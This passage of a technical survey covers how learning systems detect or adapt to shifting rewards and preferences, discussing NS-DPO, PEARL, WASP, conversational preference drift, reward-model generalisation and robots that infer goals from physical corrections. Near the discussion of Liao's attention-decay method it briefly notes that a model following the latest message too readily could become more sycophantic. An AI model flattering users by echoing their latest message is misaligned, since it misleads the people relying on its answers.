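apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes would thus double the total regret and halve the average regret per episode. They also prove that no algorithm can have a better worst case, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

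This guarantee has two main conditions. Random actions must have some minimum chance of reaching every state that needs monitoring, and the changes must be far enough apart for the agent to collect data before and after each one. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that no algorithm could detect a change in situations that its data don't cover.

The probing episodes can also be very rare. For an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the paper's formula initially gives about one probing episode in every 3,700. At that rate, 50,000 episodes include 13 probing episodes with 130 observations in total, fewer than one for each of the 200 combinations of state, action and step. That is too little data for any test to detect a change reliably.

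DARLING earned more reward than other methods in experiments of 50,000 episodes with up to 659 abrupt changes, or about one every 76 episodes. The researchers acknowledge that almost all these experiments violate the conditions of their theorem. If the environments were as small as the one above, DARLING's success probably came more from the learning algorithm it was built on than from detecting changes.

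### Why an agent can adapt faster to a new reward

An agent that restarts from scratch after every alarm wastes much of what it knows. If only the reward has changed, it could keep its knowledge of the environment. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, makes this easy by splitting the value of a state into two parts:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ if the agent starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward for each visit. The sum runs over all states.

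Suppose the robot reaches both the desk and the side table on 90% of trips, and ignore the discount for later visits. A trip to the desk is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a trip to the table is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the owner's approval of the desk drops to 60%, the robot changes one number and gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the desk, which is now less than the table's 0.63. It can switch to the table at once, without learning anything new about the route.

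A waxed floor is harder to adapt to. In a home with 20 places, R has 20 entries and M has 400. One slippery spot in the hallway can change the expected visits from every place whose route to the desk passes through it. If the robot learns M only from experience, it may have to travel from each of those places again.

This advantage is limited because M describes where the robot goes under its current policy. If the owner starts wanting parcels in the attic and the robot has never been there, M can't help it find the way.

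People also seem to adapt more easily to new rewards than to new transitions. Ida Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues tested this in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). In one experiment, participants learned that two starting points led through different middle stages to different final rewards. They then saw only the middle and final stages, where the researchers had swapped either the rewards or the paths to them. Either swap made the other starting point the better choice.

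When the researchers asked again which starting point was better, participants revised their preferences after both kinds of change, but more after the rewards had changed. An agent that relied only on the successor representation would not have adapted to the new paths, because it had not travelled from the starting points since the swap. An agent that worked through each path step by step would have adapted equally well to both changes. The results suggest that people use a mixture of the two strategies.

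This experiment measured how participants adapted to a change, not whether they could diagnose it. They saw the new rewards or paths directly, so they did not have to infer from a worse result which had changed. They also had no reason to suspect that the reported rewards were wrong.

### The assumption that the reward is true

The agents in these simulations receive their true reward. When the researchers change the target speed, they change what the agent is supposed to do, and nothing comes between the new reward function and the agent. If the delivery robot used these methods, a button that had begun to lose presses would affect each of them as follows:

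| Method | What the faulty button would look like | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Canonaco and colleagues | Worse performance | Reset the optimiser |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | A new Q-function | Learn only from recent data |
| Alegre and colleagues | A new context | Learn a new model and policy |
| Feng and colleagues | A new θʳ | Adapt to the new observed reward |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues | A change in rewards | Restart learning |

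None of these responses would lead anyone to repair the button. Fast adaptation can even make things worse, because if the button failed only at the desk, a robot with a successor representation would switch to the side table sooner.

The simulations also rely on the agent having accurate information about the state. Canonaco and colleagues represented a change in the dynamics by adding an offset to the velocity, one of the state variables, but a faulty speedometer could produce the same numbers.

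The simulated rewards are also unusually informative. In Feng and colleagues' version of Half-Cheetah, the reward at each step is minus the difference between the actual and target speeds, with a small known penalty for effort. An agent that knew this formula could work out a new target from two steps at different speeds. The delivery robot, by contrast, gets at most one button press per trip and needs dozens of deliveries to detect even a large change in its owner's taste.

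Adding a third hidden factor for the button's condition would not solve the problem, because the robot could explain the same fall in approval by changing either that factor or the one for her taste. The robot would still need a fixed reference, such as her medicine, or a second feedback channel.

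## Training language models on preferences that shift

Language model developers often collect human judgments over months or years, then train on all of them together. If people's preferences changed during that time, older judgments contradict newer ones. Ordinary preference training can't represent such a change, because it gives each response to a prompt a single score that applies at all times.

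Suppose 1,000 people compared responses A and B last year and 70% chose A, and another 1,000 compared them this year and 30% chose A. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's score was 0.85 higher than B's last year and is 0.85 lower now. In the pooled data, A won exactly half of the comparisons, so the best-fitting difference is zero. A model fit to the pooled data would therefore score the two responses equally, even though people had a clear preference in each year. With a million comparisons from each year, split the same way, the estimate would still be zero, but with a smaller margin of error.

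The result is worse if most of the data are old. If 90% of the comparisons come from last year, A's share is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, and the model learns to favour the response that most people now reject. The share would also be 66% if people had always chosen A 70% of the time and the system had recorded 10% of their choices backwards. The dates of the comparisons could help distinguish these two cases, but ordinary training ignores them.

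### Giving recent judgments more weight

Son and colleagues use the dates in a method called non-stationary direct preference optimization, or NS-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Instead, it calculates the score of response a to prompt x from the language model's own probabilities:

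r(x, a) = τ × ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + constant

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is that probability before training. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out when those responses are compared. Training adjusts the model until these scores make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

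NS-DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model but lets the scores change over time, so response A has the score r(A, t) at time t. It doesn't try to reconstruct the scores at every past moment. It estimates only those at the current time T, using all the comparisons but giving less weight to old ones:

loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × [−ln P(chosen response over the other at time T)]

In this formula, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts old judgments rather than future rewards. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by γ. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much as a new one. As γ approaches 1, NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

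The table shows the effect of different values of γ when A's share falls suddenly from 70% to 30% in a record of 100 time steps, with the same number of comparisons at each step. The last column gives the number of steps of equally weighted data that would provide about the same precision.

| γ | Estimated share for A, change after step 50 | Estimated share for A, change after step 80 | Equivalent steps of data |
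|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 50% | 62% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 45% | 59% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 33% | 44% | 39 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 6 |

A low γ removes almost all the outdated comparisons, but it leaves so few current ones that chance affects the estimate more. With 20 comparisons of A and B at each step, the estimate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points for γ = 0.7 and less than 2 for γ = 0.95. If nothing had changed, this loss of precision would bring no benefit.

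Son and colleagues derive a value for γ in a simplified model where each score is a weighted sum of d features:

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

B is an upper limit on how far the weights move in total over the T steps, so more drift requires faster forgetting. In one of the paper's simulations, eight weights move a total distance of about 3.14 in 100 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.94. A developer would have to know B in advance, but how much preferences have changed is part of what the developer wants to find out. The choice of γ mattered little in that simulation, where any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%.

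They also proved that the trained model's expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need four times as many if the reward never changes.

### Switching countries and reward models

To test NS-DPO on a language model, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three datasets in which they had created the drift. They measured how often the model scored the response preferred at the latest time step higher than the alternative, using comparisons it had not trained on.

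| Source of the judgments | Simulated change | NS-DPO against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | Gradual, from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Over 60% against about 55% |
| Two reward models | Sudden, from one model's preferences to the other's | Up to about 20 percentage points better |
| Scores for helpfulness and safety | Gradual, from helpfulness to safety | Over 10 points better |
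| One reward model | None | About the same |

NS-DPO's advantage was largest when the change was recent and affected most of the comparisons. With a sudden change that affected up to 70% of them, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. IPO, a variant of DPO that also ignores time, had the same weakness as DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt didn't help much either.

These experiments made the task easier in some ways. The researchers kept only survey answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. In the experiments with helpfulness and safety, they calculated γ from the date of the change:

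γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − date of the change)

For a change at step 81, this gives 0.76, so even the last comparisons before the change get less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. Developers with real data would first have to find when the change happened, perhaps with the methods for locating change points in comparisons.

NS-DPO adapts to a change without detecting or explaining it. It discounts old judgments at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. The simulated changes also had different causes. Moving from American to German answers switches to different people, as when the owner's brother takes over the button, while replacing one reward model with another changes the feedback channel. Nobody changed their mind in either case, but NS-DPO treated both as new preferences.

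NS-DPO would do the same if the new labels were wrong. Suppose people still choose A 70% of the time, but a software update at step 51 swaps the labels of the two responses. The recorded share for A falls to 30%, and NS-DPO trains the model to give the response most people reject, whereas ordinary DPO would train it to favor neither.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A fixed discount also discards old judgments that are still valid. Someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this with a system that uses its prediction errors to determine what to forget and for which users.

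PEARL doesn't retrain a language model. For each prompt, it chooses one of several models' responses, shows it to the user and receives a rating between 0 and 1. A small neural network predicts the ratings from information about the user and the text of each response. PEARL chooses the response with the highest value of:

predicted rating + c × ε × σ

Here σ measures how little experience PEARL has with similar combinations of users and responses. The term ε is a running average of its recent errors for this user, and c is a constant, set to 4 in the main experiments. PEARL therefore picks the response it expects the user to like best when its recent predictions for this user have been accurate, and tries less familiar responses when those predictions have been poor.

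After each rating, PEARL updates the average:

new ε = 0.3 × old ε + 0.7 × latest error

If PEARL's predictions for a user are usually off by 0.1 and the next is off by 0.5, ε jumps to 0.38. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe this as a detection delay of one interaction. But a single careless rating would have the same effect, and unlike CUSUM, PEARL has no threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

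The selective forgetting works through σ. The network represents each combination of user and response as a list of 128 numbers, g, and PEARL calculates σ = √(gᵀ U g), where U is a table of its uncertainty about these numbers and their combinations. Normally, each rating reduces the uncertainty about similar combinations, and nothing ever raises it again. PEARL adds a step for errors larger than the user's average:

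U ← U + 0.01 × error² × g gᵀ

This raises PEARL's uncertainty about combinations that resemble the surprising one and leaves its uncertainty about unrelated ones unchanged. If a user's taste in length has changed but their taste in tone has not, PEARL should mainly re-examine length. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its initial level.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed some users' ratings, so that each of those users' favourite response became their least favourite. In a gradual version, they spread the reversal over the first three of ten passes through the data. The table gives average ratings in the tenth pass. The "Greedy" system also learns from new ratings but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

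| Users whose ratings reversed | Greedy | PEARL without selective forgetting | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, suddenly | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| 50%, suddenly | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| 75%, suddenly | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
| 75%, gradually | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.641 |

When no ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy system 0.684, a difference that was not statistically significant. After 75% of users had reversed their ratings, a system that never learned from new ratings scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random (0.537).

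With 50% of users reversed, PEARL also beat methods that forget everything at the same rate. A sliding window scored at most 0.560, and gradually discounting past experience scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on the rate. This is not a direct comparison with NS-DPO, because the discounting applied to the system's confidence, not its training data. PEARL's neural network also forgets uniformly to some extent, since it retrains on only the latest 2,000 ratings.

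Selective forgetting helped much less when the change was gradual or affected a quarter of users, adding only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. PEARL also brought almost no benefit for users whose ratings were hard to predict even before the reversal, because its errors for them were already large and the reversal didn't stand out.

The surprise trigger seems to matter little. A version that added uncertainty after every rating, however accurate the prediction, scored 0.637, compared with PEARL's 0.641. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing what to forget.

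PEARL's advantage also took time to appear. In the first pass through the data, the greedy system was 1.3 points ahead when 25% of users had reversed their preferences, and the two were statistically tied at 50%. PEARL was clearly ahead only at 75%. In the gradual test, the greedy system stayed ahead through the third pass. These delays matter because real users don't rate the same responses ten times, and the average user in this test had only about three interactions.

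You can't tell from PEARL's errors why a user's ratings have changed. The simulated reversal replaces each rating r with (highest rating + lowest rating − r), the same reflection used in Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch proof. Users who had begun to confuse the two ends of the rating scale would produce the same data as users whose preferences had reversed, and PEARL would learn to give the confused users the responses they like least.

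*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule much closer to CUSUM. Its system adapts a language model to each user with a small set of extra weights. It measures how much worse the model predicts the latest exchanges with those weights than without them, and keeps a running total of the normalised differences. As in CUSUM, the total resets to zero whenever it would go negative. When the total reaches a threshold, the system updates the user's weights and restarts the total. The unpersonalised model never changes, so it serves as a fixed reference. An unusual topic should make both models' predictions worse, so much of its effect should cancel out, while a change in the user's own habits should hurt mainly the personalised model. But the total would also rise if someone else started using the account.

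### Changes within a conversation

What a user wants can also change within a few messages. Someone who said earlier that they love spicy food may now have a stomach ache. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 language models on long histories of simulated users and found that all of them did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Of the wrong answers, 29.2% matched the user's outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. The tendency to rely on old preferences was consistent but small.

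Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, trained models to give earlier messages less weight. The training examples favour a reply that fits the current session over one taken from an earlier session. The method also reduces the model's attention to a message according to its age in turns:

attention multiplier = e^(−0.5 × age / h)

In the simple version, h is always 8, so a message from ten turns ago gets a multiplier of 0.54. In the adaptive version, h is smaller when the newest message closely resembles an earlier one, because Liao assumes that similar messages are often corrections, such as "I don't love X" after "I love X". The developer's instructions at the start of the conversation keep their full weight, so users can't weaken the model's safety rules by talking for long enough.

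An AI judge preferred the adaptive model's replies to those of the original 3.8-billion-parameter model 59.0% of the time. The figure was 44.6% for ordinary DPO and 57.8% for LongPO, a method designed for long conversations. Liao also found that perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 21.7 to 25.4 with the adaptive method, 52.5 with DPO and 84.3 with LongPO.

Similarity between messages doesn't show whether the new one corrects an earlier request or adds detail to it. If a user asks for vegetarian recipes and later says "vegetarian, but without mushrooms", the close resemblance may cause the model to neglect the earlier request. Liao acknowledges this problem and adds that merely repeating a preference can also reduce the model's attention to what came before. The model sometimes switches back and forth when the user's wishes are ambiguous, and following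 the latest message too readily could make it more sycophantic.

### When a reward model fails on new data

When a reward model becomes less accurate at predicting people's choices, their preferences have not necessarily changed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested them on other datasets with the same broad aim.

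In these experiments, a small model learned from the original labels and then labelled new examples for a larger one. When both were Llama models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, the larger one beat the smaller by 1.74 percentage points on held-out examples from that dataset, but by only 0.60 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues added a penalty called ANCHOR that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training. This raised the gains to 2.32 and 4.41 points, respectively.

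ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it didn't always help. A Qwen model trained with it on another dataset scored 2.61 points lower than its smaller teacher on Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues found that the small model's imperfect labels explained only a minor part of the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets, since about 5 points remained when the larger model learned from the original labels.

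None of these preferences changed over time. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles, instructions to raters and possibly the raters' preferences, and Le and colleagues didn't separate these causes. A company that sees its reward model's accuracy fall from one year to the next may face the same mixture of causes. It could narrow them down by asking people to judge a sample of last year's comparisons again. If their choices match last year's, the fall probably comes from new prompts or response styles.

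A reward model can also make people's preferences appear to shift when they haven't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording a prompt or its responses without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. If an update changes a chatbot's style, its reward model may start to rank responses differently even though people would not.

### Three explanations for the same disagreement

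When old and new comparisons disagree, a developer can discount the old ones, treat the disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, or model several groups with different preferences. Each choice assumes a different cause of the disagreement. The table shows each choice applied to the first example, which has equal numbers of old and new comparisons, with 70% of the old ones and 30% of the new ones favouring A.

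| Response | Assumed cause | What the model learns | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount old data | People have changed their minds | They now prefer B | It may follow a faulty signal or forget people who no longer give feedback |
| Treat it as noise | One fixed preference, with errors in the labels | They are indifferent | It misses a real change |
| Model separate groups | Different people have different, stable preferences | Some prefer A and others B | It may keep serving a preference that nobody still holds |

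Noise-robust training can do more than average the labels. If a developer knows that a share e of labels is the wrong way round, the true share p follows from the observed one:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

When 90% of the comparisons are old, A's observed share is 66%. A developer who believes that 10% of the labels are wrong will correct this to (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 70%. That is the right share if the labels really were wrong, but if people have changed their minds, it is the share from before they did.

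Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a less restrictive kind of noise, in which raters may deviate from the ideal judgment in any way as long as the total stays within a budget ω. With M raters who each judge K comparisons, they prove that their method's total loss of reward grows no faster than

√(K / M) + ω

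apart from constant and logarithmic factors. More raters shrink only the first term. The paper also proves that simply pooling the labels can lead to a loss of about ω√K. With 10,000 comparisons, four raters and a budget of 50, these formulas give 100 for the new method and 5,000 for pooling.

The budget suits occasional mistakes but not a lasting change. If the probability of choosing A falls from 70% to 30% and stays there, each later comparison adds 0.4 to the deviation from the old preference, for a total of 2,000 after 5,000 comparisons. The guarantee is then weak, and it also applies to the wrong objective because it measures success by what people used to want.

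Group-based methods assume that people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Some train a separate reward model for each group, and others train the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the example, the second approach would make the model give A and B equally often. That is reasonable if both groups still use the model, but if the same people have changed their minds, half of its responses are ones that nobody prefers any more.

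*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out that a set of reward models chosen in advance also performs poorly on new preferences. It proposes inferring the current reward from a few recent choices and how long people took to make them. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can add information to the choices.

Knowing who made each comparison would help the developer choose between these explanations. If the people who rated responses in both years each switched from A to B, a change in the mix of raters can't be the whole explanation. If nobody switched but the new raters prefer B, a difference between groups is a better explanation. However, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared five public preference datasets and found only two that identify users across interactions. Even with that information, the developer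 would need a fixed reference to rule out a fault that affected everyone's labels.

### Evidence from artificial drift

Most of this evidence comes from changes that researchers created. In *PREFER* (2026), which concerns personalised summaries of reviews, a simulated user's interest moves steadily from one aspect of a product to another, and the system follows with a delay. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a language model quickly reversed its behaviour when a simulated user's preference flipped. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, so the findings depend on how well it imitates people.

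When researchers create drift artificially, they know the new preference, so they can measure exactly how well a method adapts to it. But the new labels are correct by design, so the method never has to determine whether the preferences really changed. The experiments with NS-DPO and PEARL would be more informative if they included a control in which the labels changed but the preferences did not. A method that adapted equally well in both cases would be good at following data but unable to detect when the data were wrong.

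Some evidence suggests that real preferences change enough to affect trained models. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that in three of four settings, models trained on some participants' earlier answers became less accurate over time. Xie and colleagues also tested WASP on real product reviews and scientific abstracts in chronological order. These tests measure whether a model can keep up with what people write, but they can't measure how many of WASP's updates were false alarms, because nobody recorded when the writers' preferences changed.

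## Inferring whether one person's goal has changed

A household robot with one owner may have to interpret a single unexpected correction, such as when she pushes its arm while it carries a parcel down the hallway, whereas a company with thousands of users can look for a shift in their votes.

A person who pushes a robot carrying a parcel may have a new goal, such as keeping parcels away from a vase she has just bought. She may have stumbled and bumped into the robot. She may have the same goal as before but misjudge how the robot moves, so that her push does something she didn't intend. Or she may care about something the robot can't represent, such as keeping the parcel level. The robot should adopt a new goal, ignore a bump, compensate for a misjudgement, and ask for help if it can't tell what she wants.

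### How well any known goal explains a correction

Robots that learn from corrections usually pick the best fit from a set of candidate goals. If the right goal is missing, they settle on a wrong one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot should also estimate how well any of its goals explains a correction, and learn little when none does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations of a task.

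In their model, each possible correction u has a cost C_g(u) for a person with goal g. The cost is low if the correction serves that goal well and takes little effort. The probability that she chooses u is:

P(u | g, β) = e^(−β × C_g(u)) / Σ e^(−β × C_g(v))

The sum runs over all the corrections v she could have made. If β is 0, she is equally likely to make any correction, so a push carries no information about her goal. The larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the correction with the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the goal, using Bayes' rule:

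new P(g, β) ∝ P(u | g, β) × old P(g, β)

The robot then rescales these probabilities so they add up to 1. A high β means that at least one known goal explains her behaviour well.

Suppose the delivery robot knows two goals, taking the direct route and avoiding the vase, and the owner can push it in three ways:

| Push | Cost if she wants the direct route | Cost if she wants to avoid the vase |
|---|---|---|
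| Towards the direct route | 0 | 2 |
| Away from the vase | 2 | 0 |
| Levelling the parcel | 2 | 1 |

Levelling the parcel also moves it slightly away from the vase, so the action has a slightly lower cost for someone with that goal. The next table compares a robot that assumes β = 3 with one that assigns equal initial probabilities to β = 0 and β = 3. Both robots start with equal probabilities for the two goals.

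| What the owner does | Probability that she wants to avoid the vase, β fixed at 3 | The same, β inferred | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes away from the vase | 99.7% | 79% | 41% |
| Does so twice | Over 99.9% | 90% | 20% |
| Levels the parcel | 95% | 53% | 93% |

When she pushes to level the parcel, the first robot assigns a probability near 1 to her caring about the vase, because the direct route fits the push even worse. The second robot's estimate barely changes, because it finds that neither goal explains the push. However, the second robot also learns more slowly from pushes that one of the goals does explain.

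This calculation is too slow for a real arm with many possible goals, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut during physical corrections. They compare her push with the smallest push that would have changed the path's known features, such as its height above the table, by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (size of her push² − size of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight given to effort. If she uses 5 units of force when 4.9 would have been enough, the squares differ by about 1. If 3 would have been enough, they differ by 16, and the estimate of β is about a sixteenth as large. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push that also lowers it a little was probably meant for something else.

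The robot then adjusts the weights that its goal gives to the features:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns, and p is the probability that a known feature explains the push. If p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

### Experiments with a robot arm

Twelve people gave demonstrations by guiding a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, it had low confidence in every goal.

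Another 12 people each made physical corrections while the arm followed a fixed path. The researchers afterwards calculated β with and without the feature in the robot's model. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included it (p = 0.0017).

In the final study, a further 12 people corrected a robot arm that learned as it moved. The robot's model lacked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. Each participant tried both the new method and one that learned fully from every correction. The new method produced paths significantly closer to the right one when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding their wishes, which makes sense because avoiding a wrong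 lesson doesn't teach the robot what they want.

These studies are small, and 10 of the 12 people in the last one had technical backgrounds. The researchers also showed participants the correct path before each task, so everyone had a clear and constant goal. The results support the method as protection against a missing goal, but the studies did not test whether it can detect a change of goal.

### When a missing goal looks like noise

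Perhaps the biggest limitation Bobu and colleagues see in their method is that a wrong goal can explain a correction fairly well, and the robot then treats the remaining mismatch as noise. In their experiment, when people kept the cup away from their bodies from a different starting position, some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that they cared about the laptop.

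Such mistakes are more likely when the robot considers more goals, because at least one wrong goal will usually fit a single correction. The robot needs many varied corrections to rule out every wrong goal. For example, if the owner also levels parcels in rooms without a vase, avoiding the vase no longer explains her corrections.

A low β also doesn't always mean that a goal is missing. The owner may have slipped, or she may choose her corrections in a way the formula doesn't describe. For example, people had trouble demonstrating "keep the cup close to the table" because the mathematically best path dropped straight to the table and then slid along it, while most people lowered the cup gradually. One demonstration left the robot unsure, but all 12 together pointed to the right goal.

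### Allowing the goal to switch

The method doesn't detect change either, because Bayes' rule with a fixed goal gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Suppose the owner pushes the robot towards the direct route five times, buys the vase, and then pushes it away from the vase five times. Either set of pushes alone would leave the robot about 99% sure that one of its goals explained them. After all ten, it would be practically certain that none of its goals did, just as it would be if she had alternated at random. The real-time version would gradually follow her new goal, but it can't distinguish a new goal from an old one that it had learned badly. Bobu and colleagues leave the case of people who change their minds to future work.

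To detect a change, the robot needs a model in which the goal can switch between observations. In the simplest such model, the current goal depends only on the previous one. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses this kind of model to infer a set of reward functions and which one was active at each moment.

For the delivery robot, assume a 1% chance that the owner's goal switches before each push. Also assume that 10% of her pushes are accidents, equally likely to be any of the three kinds, and that β is 3 for the rest. After a long run of pushes towards the direct route, the robot would reason as follows:

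| What happens next | Probability that she now wants to avoid the vase |
|---|---|
| One push away from the vase | 21% |
| Two in a row | 87% |
| Three in a row | 99% |
| One, followed by a push towards the direct route | 1% |

Now the order matters, and the robot can tell a slip from a change because a slip doesn't last. But as with the run-length method for tracking approval, the answer depends on the assumed rate of change. If the chance of a switch were 10% instead of 1%, the first push would raise the probability to 74%.

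Any method for inferring whether a person's goal has changed must assume something about how goals change, because a goal that can change at every step can explain any behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for the rewards that explain the behaviour with the fewest switches. This is a sensible default, but it will fail to identify someone who changes her mind often.

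People may also switch because of what has built up over time, such as tiredness or repeated failure. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network that reads the history and gives each goal k a weight f_k at every step. Their method, PRISM, combines this weight with how well the goal explains the action a taken in state s:

P(goal k at this step) = f_k × π_k(a | s) / Σ f_j × π_j(a | s)

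Here π_k(a | s) is the probability that someone pursuing goal k would take action a in state s, and the sum is over all goals j. PRISM alternates between using this formula to assign steps to goals and using those assignments to improve the network and the reward functions.

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated traveller who was more likely to give up after each collision with a barrier. The inferred goal correctly switched sharply after repeated collisions. PRISM's error in estimating the value of each position was 5.60 for the goal of giving up, compared with 6.74 for a method that assumed a single goal. For the original goal, the single-goal method did slightly better, with an error of 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40.

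They also applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. It found three goals, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. On recordings it had not trained on, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for an earlier switching method and 42% for a single goal. These scores may overstate how well PRISM predicts moves, because the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse has just made.

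A switch that PRISM detects is not always a change of objective. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, it found four "intentions": approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf goes through several of these without changing her mind. The fit also kept improving as the researchers added goals, up to their maximum of six, although the extra goals were too brief to interpret. A better fit with more goals is therefore weak evidence that the person had that many.

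Another drawback of PRISM for the delivery robot is that it analyses complete recordings, so it could help to explain last month's pushes but not to decide what to do about the latest one. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could work in real time and found that it predicted about as well but produced reward functions that were harder to interpret.

### Odd actions that come from mistaken beliefs

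All these methods can infer the wrong goal when a person misunderstands how the robot works. Suppose the owner steers it by remote control and doesn't realise how long it takes to stop. She brakes too late, and it rolls past the desk to the wall. If the robot assumes she understands its brakes, it may conclude that she wants parcels by the wall.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it:

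P(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = average over T of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value the person expects from the next state onwards, and T is the dynamics she believes in. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes T is correct and infers the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks where R is known and find the T that best explains their actions. They can then use this T to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

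One known task isn't enough, because if the owner always steers to the desk, her actions would fit a belief that every button leads there. Having her also steer to the kitchen and the charging dock rules out that explanation.

In one simulation, a user moved an object as if it had no inertia, so they kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The method correctly inferred this mistaken belief. In another, a user had mixed up the four direction buttons on a grid. A standard method that assumed she knew the buttons failed to learn her goal, but it succeeded once the researchers supplied the beliefs their own method had inferred. Estimating the goal and the beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. This is expected given Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan.

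Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant program used this inference to work out where each player was trying to go and chose controls that would take the spacecraft there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

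This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

The method depends on knowing what people want in the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without this knowledge, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. The method also assumes that beliefs stay constant. If the owner learns how the brakes work, she will steer differently even though she wants the same thing. The household could check by asking her to steer to the charging dock as a fixed reference. If she overshoots the dock as well as the desk, she probably misjudges the brakes, but if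 she overshoots only the desk, she may well want parcels by the wall.

### Whether chatbots notice a changed preference

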